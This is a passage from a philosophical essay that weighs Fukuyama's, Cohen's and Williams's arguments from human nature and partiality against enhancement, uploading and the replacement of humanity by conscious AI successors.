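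One difficulty is that if the good depends on our nature, creatures with a new nature will have a new good. Huxley's contented citizens may be flourishing by the standards that suit them. Walker has a related doubt about Fukuyama's politics. If liberal democracy is good because it suits human nature, why should it matter whether creatures with a different nature keep it? Fukuyama can answer that human beings have to make the decision, and that by their standards a life without love or struggle would be a great loss. That seems right, but people can also judge their own nature by those standards, and they may well decide that parts of it should be removed.

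Some parts of human nature are plainly bad. The anthropologist Robin Fox argued that, if natural behaviour were the basis of rights, there would be a natural right to revenge. Fukuyama replies that human nature contains conflicting tendencies and that philosophy has to rank them. Violence is natural, but so is the tendency to control it. Every known culture forbids random violence within the community, and older chimpanzees restrain violent young males. People also want to trade and accumulate property, and they can reason that they do better by trading with their neighbours than by fighting them.

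This answers Fox, but once we use reason to rank our natural tendencies, a tendency no longer gets its authority from being natural. Fukuyama's own judgements fit this view better than his theory does. In 2025 he calls rule by friends and family "deeply natural" and says that impersonal government by merit is not, though he plainly prefers the latter.

### How closely virtues and vices depend on each other

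*All Too Human*, a hostile review published by In These Times, uses Fukuyama's claim about packages of traits against him. If the genome is so complex that nobody can change one trait without upsetting the rest, genetic engineers won't get far with anything as complicated as memory or competitiveness, and there will be no posthuman future to fear. Fukuyama accepts that the genome is complex. The American Prospect quotes him as saying that the higher forms of behaviour probably come from many genes interacting with one another and with the environment. He could reply that engineers may do a lot of damage before they find out they have failed. Drugs also change people's moods without anyone needing to understand the genes involved.

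A more serious problem is that the virtues and vices Fukuyama says belong together already occur separately in some people. Some husbands love their wives and are hardly ever jealous, and some very jealous ones don't seem to love them much. Some brave people never start a fight. Fukuyama could rightly reply that a few unjealous husbands don't show what would happen if nobody were ever jealous. But the connection between love and jealousy then has to be investigated, and he states it as though it were already known.

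In *Human Nature and Enhancement* (2009), Allen Buchanan argued more generally that human nature contains bad characteristics as well as good ones, and that we have no reason to believe that removing some of the bad would always endanger the good too much. He added that we would still be able to tell what is good, since we already judge human nature by an idea of the good. He concluded that appeals to human nature obscure the debate and that we could replace them with better reasons.

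Fukuyama's remarks on cloning show what Buchanan meant. Arnhart reports that Fukuyama wants a complete ban because cloning is highly unnatural and would create an unnatural relationship, in which the child is one parent's identical twin and genetically unrelated to the other. Arnhart wonders how this differs from being a stepchild. Fukuyama could argue that being a parent's twin would confuse the child, or that the parent would be tempted to relive their own youth through the child. Those would be real reasons to object to cloning, and calling the relationship unnatural would add nothing to them.

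The best answer to Buchanan is that we can't always list our reasons in advance. A gardener may sensibly leave an old wall alone until he knows what it holds up. Human traits have developed together for a long time, and some may support others in ways that nobody has noticed. This gives us a reason for caution about any large change, but the reason gets weaker as we learn more.

### A treatment that removes aggression

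Suppose researchers develop a safe genetic treatment that removes aggression. People who receive it never want to hurt anyone, and their children inherit the change.

If a government treats every newborn to remove aggressive feelings, the argument from equality gives almost no reason to object. Within a few generations everyone will have the same altered nature, and nobody will have been born to rule anyone else. Fukuyama might say that people without aggressive feelings lack part of the human range of emotions, and so part of Factor X. But he would hardly conclude that these people have weaker rights than others.

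It would be very different if the government treated only the children of the poor. The others could then bully them with little fear of resistance, which is close to what Jefferson had in mind. In 2025 Fukuyama asks whether we really want the power to make people "more servile", and who would exercise it. His fear is reasonable here. The treated children would have the same rights as before but be less able to defend them, and that is enough to condemn the policy, whether or not their essence had changed.

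The argument from goods applies to both policies. A country that treated all its citizens might have trouble finding soldiers, which would matter if its neighbours had not done the same. Fukuyama has also worried about losing remarkable people. Mr_Farlops, in *Intellectual expresses skepticism about our posthuman future*, relays a 2002 *New York Times* article in which Fukuyama admits the evil that Caesar and Napoleon did but wonders what we would lose if medicine removed that type of personality from society. The loss would have to be considerable to justify keeping that type, because a great many people died in their wars.

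Fukuyama's earlier work suggests a better objection. As Walker explains, Fukuyama borrows from Plato the idea of *thymos*, a part of the soul connected with anger, shame and pride, which makes people demand recognition from others. In his theory of history, this demand leads people to choose democracy. If the treatment removed people's anger along with their wish to hurt others, they would be peaceful, but they might no longer protest when an employer cheated them or an official insulted them.

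Whether this would happen depends on what the treatment removes. Anger need not lead to violence, since most people are sometimes furious without hitting anyone. In a May 2002 talk on *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama said that we should steer technology towards clearly therapeutic aims and away from redesigning human beings. That would allow doctors to treat a man whose brain injury makes him attack strangers, but not a man who merely has a worse temper than average. A cautious government could go a little further and offer violent adults a reversible drug with the same effect. If the drug made them unable to stand up for themselves, they could stop taking it, whereas an inherited change might reach millions of people before anyone noticed the problem. If they stopped being violent but still protested about things such as low pay, Fukuyama would have much less reason to refuse the treatment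 to their children.

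## Human nature applied to uploads and AI successors

Fukuyama bases equal rights on a nature that people inherit in their genes. His account gives no quick answer about uploads and artificial minds, because he describes Factor X in two ways. Sometimes it is a combination of capacities such as reason, language and emotion, and sometimes it is the genetic endowment that enables human beings to develop them. Computers don't inherit genes, so the second description would exclude uploads and artificial minds, while the first might not. He rarely has to choose between the descriptions, because so far everyone with the capacities has also had the genes.

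### Capacities or genes

If Factor X is a set of capacities, any mind that has them has Factor X. If the woman in the copy upload survives the scan, she still makes promises, tells jokes and worries about her sister. Artificial successors that could do the same would have Factor X too, and a state that denied them rights would repeat the mistake of societies that denied rights to women and black people.

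If Factor X is the genetic endowment, the copy upload and every artificial successor lack it. But then it is hard to see why the endowment matters. Suppose a doctor finds that a bus driver's cells store their genetic information in a molecule unknown to science. The man has two children, follows the news and is ashamed of his singing. Biologists would be fascinated, but nobody would take away his vote. Genes seem to matter because of what they allow people to become, and a computer program that allows somebody to become the same thing should matter for the same reason.

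The gradual upload makes the genetic view look even odder. At the end the woman has no DNA in her brain but still has it in the rest of her body, and it would be strange if her rights depended on that remaining DNA.

Fukuyama appealed to the human genetic endowment to explain why babies have moral status before they can reason. His explanation works even if human genes are only one way to qualify for that status. A newly built artificial mind that couldn't yet speak, but would learn to, might qualify through its design.

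Fukuyama still uses both descriptions. In *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*, a 2026 conversation with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, he said it was a little crazy to deny that a "core of capacities" makes us human. He also appealed to DNA's role in every species, though he admitted that it is hard to get from DNA to actual behaviour.

When Fukuyama judges particular creatures, he looks at their capacities. In a 2025 podcast interview, which Walker published as *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, he considered whether Neanderthals would have had rights. He thought most people would not regard them as human, but that they would have deserved protection because they would have felt pain and it would have been a tragedy to tear their babies from them. Whether they should vote would depend on whether they could make political choices, and he pointed out that children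 can't vote either. By that standard, an artificial mind that can feel and do everything an adult citizen can should have a vote.

### Whether a "human whole" is a third option

Fukuyama might refuse to choose between capacities and genes. Since he called Factor X a "human whole", he could say Factor X is the way human capacities work together. For instance, fear makes a mother more attentive to her child, and reason stops her from locking him indoors.

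Fukuyama's account describes people well, but it doesn't exclude uploads, which would keep the connections between fear and reason. The capacities of AI successors might be connected differently and would still form a whole. Even if some people would miss the human kind of whole, Fukuyama would have to explain why only that kind gives its owner rights.

He could instead define the human whole to include childhood, hunger, family life, ageing and death as well as a mind. The uploaded woman has had a childhood and can still die, but AI successors might have none of this. This definition fits some human beings badly, though. If medicine stopped a childless woman from ageing, she would have less of the human whole than her grandmother had, but she wouldn't have weaker rights.

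The idea of a whole is more useful for explaining what is distinctive about a human life than for deciding who deserves respect. Someone can believe that nothing else will ever be quite like growing up, falling in love and burying one's parents, and still think a conscious machine has rights.

### Fukuyama on machines that think

*Our Posthuman Future* briefly discusses artificial intelligence, in a passage Walker quotes in his notes on the book. Fukuyama complains that researchers avoid the question of consciousness by changing the subject. The Turing test counts a machine as intelligent if nobody can distinguish its conversation from a person's, and he calls it a mystery why passing should be evidence of anything about the machine's inner life. He expects machines to come very close to human intelligence but thinks they are very unlikely to become conscious, because nobody can explain how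 they would acquire fear, hope or sexual desire.

He added that conscious machines would prove human beings to be "nothing more than complicated machines", with important consequences for human dignity. Such machines would not obviously lower human dignity. If somebody built a silicon mind that could love and suffer, we would learn that some machines can love and suffer, but not that people can't.

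Fukuyama had hardly changed his mind by 2025. He told Walker that the Turing test was ridiculous, since chatbots already pass for human in many respects and most people still think they lack consciousness and emotion. In an example he borrowed from Robert Wright's book *Nonzero*, a woman pulls her hand out of a flame because it hurts, but engineers could program a robot with a heat sensor to do the same without feeling pain. They could also build a machine that acts angry without being angry. Fukuyama thinks inner feeling is "kind of crucial" to believing that an AI is really a human being, but he has no idea how anyone could tell whether an AI has it.

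These objections depend on machines feeling nothing, so they don't apply to the uploads and successors, which the cases assume to be conscious. If anything, they count in favor of the uploads and successors. If Fukuyama thought genes were what mattered, he could have simply objected that computers have none. Instead he objects that machines lack feelings, and someone who makes that objection should be ready to drop it when the feelings are present.

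He also doubted that a superintelligent machine could design a better political order than liberal democracy. He said that political intelligence depends on context, since what works in one part of India may fail in another, and that the best leaders also draw on experiences that help them understand other people. This doubt is about experience rather than consciousness, and it applies to newcomers more than to machines as such. An upload would keep her experience, and an artificial mind could gain some by living among people for thirty years.

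One of Fukuyama's points holds even if the successors are conscious. A mind could have experiences, and even enjoy its life, without the full range of human emotions that he considers the source of our values. When Walker asked him to imagine a society of AIs without *thymos*, the demand for recognition, he replied that it was never going to happen. Uploads would have the full range, but AI successors might not, depending on their engineers or on how training turned out.

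Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman go further in The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* (2011). They criticise Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, who wanted to build machines that are kind because they want to be and not because rules restrain them. Keiper and Schulman imagine a child asking a robot babysitter for a bowl of ice cream. The robot would have to consider nutrition, whether the child had eaten his dinner and how sad he was, and no amount of computing power would enable it to work out how much each should count. They think a machine can't understand what people want unless it has longings of its own. They quote Hans Jonas, who held that only living things have needs, because an organism must constantly renew itself to survive. They conclude that a being without longings very similar to ours can't be our friend.

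Jonas may have explained why a calculator doesn't want anything, but his point is much less convincing about a conscious mind that has to find electricity, replace worn-out parts and protect itself from others. The uploaded woman would presumably still miss her sister, even without a metabolism. Even if AI successors had longings too strange for them to be our friends, they could still be friends with one another.

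### Uploads and ageing

In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* (The New Atlantis, 2003), the political scientist Charles Rubin gives a reason to doubt that an upload would remain the same person. He attacks people he calls "extinctionists", who welcome the replacement of biological humanity by machines. One of them, the roboticist Hans Moravec, holds that a person is a pattern that could run on other machinery, and that "the rest is jelly". Rubin replies that a man of 45 isn't quite who he was at 16, because his longings and duties have changed along with his body. A mind that moved into a machine, thought much faster and never forgot anything would change far more. Rubin says it would relate to its former self as an adult relates to his baby picture, which he knows is of him only because others have told him so.

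The changes Rubin describes come mostly from faster thinking and perfect memory, which neither upload case includes. His comparison is also less alarming than he intends, since most people are glad they grew up. He is more persuasive about the distant future, because Moravec himself expected immortal minds to keep replacing parts of themselves to keep up with their competitors. Their old memories and interests would end up in "a dusty archive". A woman who uploaded to escape death would then get much less than she had hoped for, though because of competition rather than the upload itself.

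Fukuyama has a different worry, about longevity. He told Walker that a longer life is good for the person who gets it, but that routine life extension would be a disaster for society because people's attitudes reflect the period they grew up in. He mentioned Castro and Franco, who lived long after their political lives should have ended, and the old joke that economics advances one funeral at a time. Uploads might never die, which is a reason to limit how long anyone can hold office, and perhaps to worry if most people upload, but one woman's decision would make little difference.

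Fukuyama therefore has no good objection to the gradual upload, and none to the copy upload if the woman survives it. She keeps the capacities that he thinks make people human. She may lose some human goods, such as a good dinner, but she is an adult and can decide what to give up.

### Living alongside more capable minds

Fukuyama's argument from equality warns that people who no longer share a nature will stop treating one another as equals. The argument is strongest where humans live alongside more capable minds. He told Walker that medieval aristocrats were taller and more mentally developed than the poor because they ate better, and that these differences reinforced the belief in political classes. Those differences would be tiny compared with the difference between a human lawyer and an artificial one that could read a thousand contracts in the time she took to read one page.

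Fukuyama's way of matching rights to capacities could make this worse. If Neanderthals might not have deserved the vote because they reasoned less well than we do, a superior mind could make the same argument about us. The best answer is that voting requires only a certain level of understanding. A professor doesn't get two votes, and humans would still understand what an election is for, however clever the other minds were. Those minds might not accept this answer, though. Bostrom rightly observed that modern societies protect people of very unequal talents, but every talented minority so far has needed everybody else's work.

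Fukuyama thinks the main issue will be whether we let machines make life-and-death decisions about human beings, and he suspects that we will. In another instalment of Mounk's *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama*, Fukuyama worries about a generation that can't do anything without an AI, just as many young people already can't read a map. These worries would apply even if machines had feelings, since a conscious and well-meaning machine could make people just as helpless.

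Keiper and Schulman fear that liberty will become meaningless once machines know better than we do what is good for us. They cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who proposed an "AI Nanny". Their fear goes too far, because my doctor knows better than I do what I should eat, and I still value being free to order chips. Unlike my doctor, though, a machine might be there when I order. They also describe two popular pictures of life among machines that do all the hard work. In one, people take up painting and philosophy. In the other, they grow fat in front of screens, like the humans in the film *WALL-E*. They think both pictures distort human beings, who are at once needy and ambitious and so can't do without virtue.

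In the two successions, these problems would affect only the last few generations, who would be old and increasingly outnumbered and would need firm guarantees. After the last human died, nobody would be left whose equality with the successors could be in danger. The successors might oppress one another, particularly if engineers had built some of them to serve the rest, and Fukuyama's argument would count against that as it does against breeding people with saddles on their backs. But it doesn't count against a world of artificial equals. Someone moved only by this argument should be more afraid of sharing the Earth with superior minds for ever than of leaving it to them.

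### Human goods and other goods

Fukuyama's argument from goods holds that what is good for us depends on our natural desires and how they fit together. It seems more promising as an objection to succession, because a world without humans contains no human flourishing. But if a creature's good depends on its nature, the successors will have goods of their own, and by stipulation their lives are at least as good as ours. To call the change a loss, Fukuyama would need a further premise, either that human goods are better than the successors' goods, which is hard to reconcile with the stipulation, or that human goods are worth keeping even where others are just as good. His argument supplies neither premise, because he was warning people against damaging their own lives, and nobody in a peaceful succession has to live a damaged life.

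Rubin denies that we can compare human life with the lives of our machine descendants. One of our distant ancestors was a lemur, which could hardly have imagined a good human life and would panic in our world. He thinks we share far more with the lemur than machine descendants would share with us, and that we can't count on them to feel love, curiosity or compassion. In his view, the splendid future that extinctionists describe is one that would please human beings.

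This is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know that the successors' lives will be wonderful. But the lemur's ignorance didn't make human life worse. If we can't judge the successors' goods, we can't say that the world would be worse with them in it, only that we would be giving up something we know for something we don't. That is a strong practical reason not to volunteer, but it gets weaker the more the successors resemble us, because people could recognise friendship, grief or curiosity in a machine without knowing much else about it.

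Rubin also rejects the claim that evolution requires us to make way for successors. He says that nothing in evolutionary theory gives us "any obligation to commit suicide". This answers people who regard replacement as the next step in a cosmic process, but not Shiller, who argues from the quality of the successors' lives.

In an essay written for the President's Council on Bioethics and republished in The New Atlantis (2008), Rubin says that transhumanists can't call the future they envision progress. Progress requires a goal, he argues, but they locate human dignity in our ability to overcome whatever nature has given us, so every condition we reach is another one to leave behind. He proposes instead that dignity is a matter of giving morally responsible people their due in their actual relations with one another. He hopes people in the distant future will be as recognisable to us as those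 of 2,000 years ago are.

Shiller does have a goal, though, which is better lives. And Rubin's account of dignity, like Habermas's, could include artificial persons. Rubin's hope for a recognisable future can help us decide which successors to prefer, but it doesn't show that they have to be human.

### Five million years of evolution

People may mind succession because human nature would disappear or because somebody would design what came next. To separate these reasons, suppose that nobody ever builds an artificial mind or edits a gene. Over the next five million years, mutation and natural selection turn our descendants into creatures as different from us as we are from our ape ancestors of five million years ago, whose brains were about as big as a chimpanzee's. The new creatures are conscious and live as well as the AI successors would, but they aren't human.

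Suppose evolution brought about the same loss of human nature as succession, without anyone designing the resulting creatures. If that would not be a tragedy, the loss of human nature can't be what is wrong with succession, and if it would be, design can't be what makes succession tragic.

One could reply that people can be blamed for succession but not for evolution. If a river slowly washes away a village, the villagers lose as much as if a company had demolished it, but only the company can be guilty. Still, there would be little to blame the company for if all the villagers had moved out happily and nobody missed the place. A defender of human nature who wants to blame the people behind succession therefore has to say that the evolved future would be a loss too. Rubin may agree, since he accepts that biological or astronomical changes will end humanity sooner or later and calls the distant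 possibility of our extinction chilling. Yet hardly anyone regrets that our ape ancestors evolved into us. We aren't impartial, because we benefited from that change, but our successors wouldn't be impartial about replacing us either.

The speed of the change might matter instead. Five million years is about 200,000 generations, and no parent among them would notice that the children were becoming a different kind of creature, whereas AI succession might take a century or two. But if speed were the only problem, people could make succession acceptable by slowing it down enough, perhaps by starting with uploads and altering each new generation of minds very slightly. Someone who still objected might care that the evolved creatures would be our descendants. That concern is understandable, but it isn't concern for human nature, since those descendants would no longer be human.

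Human nature disappears in both the designed and the undesigned succession, so Fukuyama's objections to them are much the same. His warning about unpredictable results applies especially to the designed succession, in which engineers would replace emotions that evolution tested over hundreds of thousands of years. Competition among firms does involve trial and error, but over years instead of millennia, and it rewards what sells. These are good reasons to doubt beforehand that the successors would live well. If they did live well, Fukuyama could object to either succession only by adding that humanity is worth keeping for its own sake.

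## Partiality: valuing humanity because it exists and is ours

Unlike Fukuyama, the Marxist political philosopher G. A. Cohen (d. 2009) gave an argument that humanity is worth keeping for its own sake. His argument applies to valuable things in general, including statues and colleges. He doesn't assume that mastery is a vice, that designed people lose authorship of their lives, or that humans have a special essence.

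### Why eleven may not beat ten

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a "bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when we could replace it with something of greater value. Suppose an artist could scrape off a painting worth 10 on some scale and use the canvas for one worth 11. If only total value matters, this is the same as improving the old painting by 1. Cohen thinks this leaves out the loss of the old painting, which the new one's value doesn't cancel. Someone who cares about paintings, and not only about how much value they contain, has a reason to leave the old one alone.

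The reason can be outweighed. If the new painting were worth 50, Cohen might agree to the exchange, but he would think we should still regret losing the old one.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, imagine that Michelangelo carved his *David* from a unique material and then realised that he could have used it to make a better *Eve*. On Cohen's view, we should keep the *David* even though the *Eve* would be better. Now suppose there is enough material left for the *Eve* as well, but as soon as Michelangelo finishes it, he thinks of a better sculpture that he could make only by using up the *Eve*. Losing the *Eve* seems much less bad than losing the *David*, although both exist. Pugh and colleagues conclude that much of our reluctance to lose the *David* comes from its long history with us.

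A consequentialist, who judges actions by the value of their results, can reply to Cohen that historical significance can itself be a source of value, as Sass (2021) observes in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*. If the *David* is worth 10 as a sculpture and its history adds 3, keeping it is better than replacing it with something worth 11. Humanity has a long history, so this reply would give it some protection too, but that protection would depend on what humanity has been through and not merely on its existence.

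### Two ways of valuing something

Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the value it contains. In particular valuing, I value a good thing as the particular thing it is, the way a visitor to Florence may value the *David*. In personal valuing, I value a thing because of its relation to me. A woman may keep her wedding dress for forty years and refuse to exchange it for a finer one. A stranger has no such reason to treasure the dress, but he can see why he shouldn't throw it away.

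Cohen applies both to human beings. As Pugh and colleagues quote him, we have a reason to preserve human beings because they have a certain form of value, and an additional reason "that they are us". He wouldn't want to remove all our bad features, perhaps not even envy, because he thinks they are part of the package we cherish. Fukuyama also wanted to keep some of our faults, but because he predicted that we would lose our virtues along with them. Cohen doesn't need this prediction, since we can cherish a fault without believing that any virtue depends on it.

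Cohen also avoids a standard objection to valuing human nature, that blind evolution produced it and could easily have produced something else. He could say that if we had evolved differently, we would have had the same reason to keep that other nature.

### Williams and the aliens

The philosopher Bernard Williams reached a similar view in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He thought that there was no cosmic point of view from which anything could matter, and so human beings have no cosmic importance. But we are important to ourselves, and he didn't think our loyalty to humanity needed any support from the cosmos. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, quote his example of a burning building. When we hear that human beings are trapped inside, we send help for that reason alone, without first asking what makes them valuable.

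Williams also imagined benevolent, reasonable aliens who are much better than us at running peaceful societies. They propose to manage us for the better, which involves painlessly removing our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Someone who thinks it wrong to favour one's own species might feel bound on principle to welcome the aliens. Williams thought human beings could reasonably resist, and that the question would be which side we were on.

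This example is less decisive than it looks, because the aliens would be taking over our government. People could resist that to defend self-rule, as they would if another human country tried it, without any special loyalty to the species. That reason doesn't apply to the designed succession, where nobody takes over by force. The remaining idea is that people can accept a correct calculation of which creatures would live best and still not think it settles what they should do.

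### The cost that Shiller leaves out

Shiller asks us to make sacrifices for future generations only when those sacrifices are small compared with the gain. Cohen and Williams can agree with this but deny that ending humanity would be such a sacrifice.

Shiller finds it hard to see what value we have that artificial creatures would lack. Cohen would say this is the wrong thing to look for. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* (2016), another paper by Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, uses Tom Hurka's example of a man who meets a replica of his wife. The replica has all his wife's good qualities, but he hasn't shared his life with her, so he has no reason to favour her as he favours his wife. Humanity could be irreplaceable in the same way, even if its successors had all our good qualities and more.

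Some opponents of succession answer Shiller's charge of bias by comparing loyalty to the species with loyalty to a family. They wouldn't have their relatives sterilised to make room for kinder and cleverer strangers, and they feel similarly about humanity. Their loyalty doesn't depend on thinking their relatives are better than anyone else's. The philosopher Robert Adams suggested in 1979 that we can legitimately prefer humanity's continuation to its replacement by a more excellent species.

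Unlike Sandel's and Habermas's objections, the objection from partiality doesn't depend on how the successors got their character. It applies just as much to the undesigned succession, because humanity ends there too.

### How large a gain would be enough?

In *The Truth in Conservatism*, Harry Brighouse (2007) quotes Cohen telling readers not to expect him to say how far we should honour his conservative truth when it conflicts with other truths. This gap is serious here because Shiller hopes for a utopia that would benefit every later generation.

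Suppose each human generation is worth 10 and each generation of successors is worth 20. Over a thousand generations, humanity would be worth 10,000 and the successors 20,000. If humanity gets a fixed bonus of 100 for being here already, the successors are still worth far more. If a replacement has to be worth three times as much as the thing it replaces, humanity should stay, however many generations there are. Both rules could be called a "bias" towards humanity, so using that word doesn't settle which is right.

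The larger kind of protection is harder to justify, because Cohen's bias favours things that exist, and most of those thousand human generations don't exist yet. A defender of humanity could reply that humanity itself exists now and has a future to lose, just as a college exists although most of its future students haven't been born. But even then, a large enough gain would outweigh the bias, since Cohen never claimed it was absolute.

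Keeping some human beings would be easier than keeping the whole Earth for them. Even Shiller would allow a few small communities to remain. If humans kept 1 per cent of the resources, and value were proportional to resources, the total in the example would be 19,900 instead of 20,000. Even a small bias in favour of existing things would justify giving up the difference of 100.

Cohen's view therefore supports a strong case against extinction and a much weaker one against a drastic reduction. Someone who would be nearly as upset to see humanity reduced to a few reservations as to see it die out probably minds our losing control of the world rather than the loss of humanity.

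### People, species or culture

If we value only the people alive now, neither succession destroys anything we value, because they all live out their lives. A bias towards living people would instead support extending their lives, and Pugh and colleagues point out that Cohen's view seems to favour this over creating new generations. That preference would count against ordinary parenthood as well as building artificial minds, so anyone who wants humanity to continue must value something that can outlive its present members.

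Cohen gives the example of All Souls College, Oxford. He wants the college to keep its identity, though it need not stay exactly as it is. Its members have come and gone for centuries, and Pugh and colleagues add that its identity survived the move from quills to computers. Turning the chapel into a gym would endanger that identity. Humanity could likewise change a good deal, and have all its members replaced many times, and still be the thing we value.

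But a college doesn't require new members to be descended from the old ones. If artificial minds grew up among human beings, spoke their languages, sang their songs and argued about their politics, they might carry on most of what the last humans cared about. Someone who values humanity chiefly as a culture should mind this succession much less than one in which the successors archive Shakespeare but never read him.

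Cohen's phrase "they are us" suggests that he valued more than a culture, but it isn't obvious who "we" are. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* compares two theories. Animalists hold that each of us is a human organism, so no computer could be one of us. On the psychological approach, we are minds or selves, so a computer couldn't be one of us if minds need living brain tissue. But if functionalism is true, some conscious AIs might count as unusually gifted members of our own group, and if only they survived, we might not have gone extinct. Sauchelli doubts that current AI systems qualify.

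People who worry about human extinction already use the word "humanity" loosely. As Sauchelli notes, the philosopher Toby Ord includes in it any new kinds of moral agent we give rise to. Hilary Greaves says our descendants evolving into a different species would not in itself be a cause for concern.

These theories explain what sort of thing each of us is, which doesn't settle whom we should be loyal to. If we are minds, a conscious creature from another galaxy is the same sort of thing as we are, but we share no past with her. Pugh and colleagues therefore base loyalty to humanity on the history that all and only human beings share, in which they developed the abilities that set them apart from other animals. Artificial minds brought up by humans would have missed most of this history, but they would share in whatever came next, and after a few centuries it might seem pedantic to call them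 strangers.

One could insist that the bodies matter too. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns proposes to define humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, partly because it may matter to us that human bodies go on existing and achieving things. Sauchelli replies that we would need to know why this kinship matters enough to guide our choices. Cohen could answer that attachment is reason enough, as it is for the bride who keeps her dress. But human bodies take up a good part of a planet, far more room than a dress, so attachment alone may not be enough to justify preserving them.

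### Uploads who are still ours

The woman in the gradual upload keeps her history with other people. If she survives, her husband is still married to the person he met thirty years ago and hasn't exchanged her for a better wife. The same is true of the copy upload if she survives the scan. Uploading might even conserve her, if she would otherwise die. Pugh and colleagues make this argument about life-extending drugs, which preserve abilities and memories that people would otherwise lose to old age.

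Cohen would probably have disliked the gradual upload as well. He describes a man, much of him already artificial, who surveys his remaining flesh, including parts of his brain, and replaces the defective bits with perfect artificial substitutes. Cohen calls this "surely a ghastly scenario", but Pugh and colleagues report that he explains this reaction by the idea that "certain things are to be taken as they come". He treats that idea as separate from particular and personal valuing, and it is very close to Sandel's. A reader who rejects Sandel's argument can therefore accept the man's replacements and keep the rest of Cohen's view.

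How a change relates to what came before might still matter. Pugh and colleagues call a change "organic" if it respects the existing value of a thing and doesn't break our sense of its heritage. Speed alone doesn't determine whether a change is organic. A college could install electricity in a week without harm, but a glass tower in the middle of an old quadrangle would be wrong for the college even if it took a century to build. Pugh and colleagues are somewhat drawn to the view that synthetic body parts are inorganic, but they admit that the notion of organic change is still obscure.

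It seems more useful to ask what uploads would keep doing. If everyone uploaded and kept their marriages, friendships and family quarrels, a great deal of what we value about humanity would survive. If they then edited themselves until they no longer cared about one another, most of it would be gone, even though each small edit might have seemed harmless.

### The comparison with racial loyalty

A racist could also say "They are us" about white people. He could add that he doesn't think they are superior and only wants them to continue.

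Williams replied that the two prejudices have different structures. For most people, "it's a human being" is a reason that needs no further support. Racists who try to defend themselves usually look for further reasons, such as the false claim that the people they exclude are lazy or stupid. *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement* adds that, on Williams's account, other racists never reflect on their attitude.

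This is a weak defence, because a racist can also discriminate without giving reasons. A landlord who turns away black tenants simply because they aren't his own people behaves no better than one who justifies it with a theory about them. Savulescu argues that Williams fails to show that the human prejudice differs morally from racism and sexism.

A better reply draws on Hurka's view that reasonable loyalty to a group depends on its members' shared history and the good that came of it. Former SS soldiers share a history, but it is an evil one and gives them no reason to favour one another. Citizens who have built a national health service together have a better claim to loyalty, even if most of them have never met. Humanity's record is mixed but includes a lot of good. White people as such have no comparable joint achievement, and much of what they have done as white people has been to exclude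 others.

Loyalty can also wrong people. The landlord turns away people who already exist and need somewhere to live, whereas declining to build artificial successors turns nobody away. But once the successors existed, anyone who refused them homes or votes because they weren't human would be behaving like the landlord.

Neither point makes loyalty to humanity a secure reason to oppose succession by artificial minds. Defenders of this loyalty have to point to things that people have made and lived through together to show that being human isn't like having a certain skin colour. But the more the loyalty depends on such things, the easier it is for artificial minds to earn a share in it. Someone who says that no machine could ever belong, whatever it had shared with us, is relying on biology alone, which makes the comparison with race much harder to reject.

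### A weak reason, and when it is enough

Pugh and colleagues conclude that Cohen's view does not support a sweeping objection to enhancement. Other values can outweigh the bias, and Cohen says that justice always does. Improving something is also different from replacing it. In one of their examples, Charles takes a drug to reduce the pathological envy that is ruining his marriage to Charlotte. Charlotte would be loyal to Charles if she encouraged him, but not if she left him for a less envious man. The parents in the embryo case could similarly say that they are improving humanity very slightly and not replacing anyone.

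They do think the bias could count against some radical changes. Robert Sparrow has raised the possibility of changing the species so that all babies are girls, which might count as an enhancement. Even if the results were better, we could reasonably prefer not to make such a break with human life as it has been. Succession would be a far greater break, so Cohen's view gives a stronger objection to replacing humanity than to the genetic improvements that Sandel, Habermas and Fukuyama mainly wrote about.

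The strength of the objection is less clear. Pugh and colleagues test loyalty to humanity by changing Williams's example of the burning building. If the human beings inside are permanently unconscious, we feel much less pressure to send every available fire engine, which suggests that the original example mostly shows concern for persons. If we can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent alien who thinks and feels as a person does, they believe we must save the alien. It seems permissible to choose the human because she is human only when both are persons. They conclude that partiality to humanity is a weak reason that counts only after we have met our duties to all persons.

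A weak reason can be enough when nothing stronger opposes it. In the burning building, the alien already exists and will die if we save the human, but before a designed succession begins, there are no artificial persons to save. Future well-being still matters, but Shiller allows that we may do nothing wrong if we never replace ourselves. People who prefer to go on having children therefore don't need a loyalty to humanity strong enough to override a duty. They would need a far stronger loyalty to justify switching off artificial persons who already existed, and neither Cohen nor Williams gives them grounds for one.

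## Do the three arguments explain the repugnance?

Someone can have a good reason to oppose AI succession even if their repugnance at it has a different cause. We can test how well the arguments of Sandel, Habermas and Fukuyama fit the repugnance by looking for cases where people feel it although the wrong described is absent, and cases where that wrong is present but people don't feel repugnance.

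### Tutors, chimeras and mood drugs

Sandel's own example shows that a drive to mastery doesn't always provoke repugnance. He thinks parents who hire an expensive college consultant show the same drive as parents who edit an embryo. Other people may find such parents ridiculous, but few are disgusted. The degree of mastery doesn't explain the difference, since ten years of tutoring could easily change a child more than one small edit. Repugnance can also arise where there is almost no drive to mastery. Hardly anyone in the undesigned succession tried to master anything, but a reader who is appalled that humanity ends won't feel much better on learning that nobody planned it.

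Habermas's main example of revulsion is the chimera, a mixture of species, but his argument is about authorship. A pig that grows a human kidney has no life story to be the author of. Or suppose that human and pig cells fuse by accident in a laboratory, and the result grows up able to talk. Many people would find this creature revolting, even though nobody designed it or had any plans for it. It therefore has as good a claim to be the author of its life as Carla, who got her musical talent by chance.

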